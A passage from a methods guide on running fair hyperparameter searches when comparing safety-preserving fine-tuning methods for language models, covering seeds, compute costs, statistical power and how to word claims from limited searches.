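4. Compare safety at matched capability. For example, the researcher could consider only configurations whose task accuracy is within two points of the best ordinary fine-tuned model, then pick the safest. Both methods must follow the same rule. The accuracy test also has to be large enough for the limit to mean something. At 80% accuracy, a standard error of one point takes 1,600 questions. Reading some of the answers will show whether a model has become incoherent.

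5. Train the chosen configurations again with several new seeds, and leave the original search run out of the average. A study with more than one new method also needs a correction for multiple tests.

6. Test at least two sizes in each of two model families, to separate the effects of size and family.

7. Publish every run, including the failures. Cooper and colleagues recommend a log with everything needed to repeat the search, such as the code, seeds, ranges and results. Wen and colleagues released their code and run records. With such a log, readers can calculate the expected best score for their own budget, or the sensitivity.

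### The number of runs and what to cut first

A modest study might compare one new method with one baseline on four models, a small and a large one from each of two families. If each method is tried with 20 configurations on each model, the search takes 2 × 4 × 20 = 160 runs. Rerunning each chosen configuration with five new seeds adds 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 runs, for a total of 200 runs.

If the runs take as long as Li's did (14 minutes at 1.5 billion weights and five and a half hours at 7 billion), the study needs about 573 GPU-hours, only 23 of them for the small models. The answers must also be scored, and 500 prompts per run would produce 100,000 answers.

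The table shows how the cost falls with successive cuts. Each row keeps the cuts above it.

| Plan | Runs, small models | Runs, large models | Total runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 100 | 100 | 200 | 573 |
| Search six learning rates only | 44 | 44 | 88 | 252 |
| Try three reused rates on large models | 44 | 32 | 76 | 186 |
| Three final seeds instead of five | 36 | 24 | 60 | 140 |

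Evaluators who must cut back a hyperparameter search should cut the minor settings first. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with PiSSA, tuning the batch size at a poorly chosen learning rate gave at most 16.1% accuracy, while tuning the learning rate gave about 20.6% at any of three batch sizes. When computing time is limited, they recommend fixing the batch size at a small or medium value, which saves more than half the GPU-hours.

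The next best option is to reduce the search on the large models, provided that the reused learning rate passes the three-value check. Cutting seeds should come later because it saves less and considerably reduces statistical power. Suppose the new method's true advantage is one standard deviation on all four models. With five seeds per model, pooling gives 20 runs for each method, and an ordinary t-test would detect the advantage about 87% of the time. With three seeds per model, it would do so about 65% of the time.

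Skipping the baseline's search would cut 80 runs from the full plan, but it would bring back the bias the study is meant to remove. Reusing the validation prompts as test prompts would save almost nothing.

If even 140 GPU-hours is too much, the researcher can run the full plan on only the small models in about a day on one GPU and limit the conclusion to that size. Some methods also need less training than this plan assumes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues got 400 checkpoints from 80 training runs on a single GPU, and SafeLoRA could modify those checkpoints without further training.

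### What a limited search can support

Many researchers cannot afford even the reduced plan. They can still make useful claims if the wording matches the search.

To show that a new method can beat a baseline, researchers need to search the baseline's hyperparameters thoroughly, but they can tune the new method much less. If one untuned configuration of the new method beats the best of 20 baseline configurations, and does so again with new seeds and new prompts, tuning the new method could only increase its lead. To show that a method does not work, researchers need to search its hyperparameters widely.

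Comparing two methods at their default settings is also legitimate if the researcher describes the comparison that way. Many people use the defaults, so it is useful to know which method gives them a safer model. However, the result does not show which method is better when both are tuned.

Researchers who compare methods using a small search should include the comparison's limits in their main claim. They could write, for example, "With six learning rates for each method, the new method gave fewer harmful answers at equal accuracy on two Llama and two Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights." Cooper and colleagues prove that a version of random search can prevent contradictory conclusions, but their guarantee holds only up to a stated limit on computing time.

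If the ranking of methods differs between models, the researcher should report each model's result separately. An average over a model that became safer and one that became less safe would not help a developer choose a method for either.
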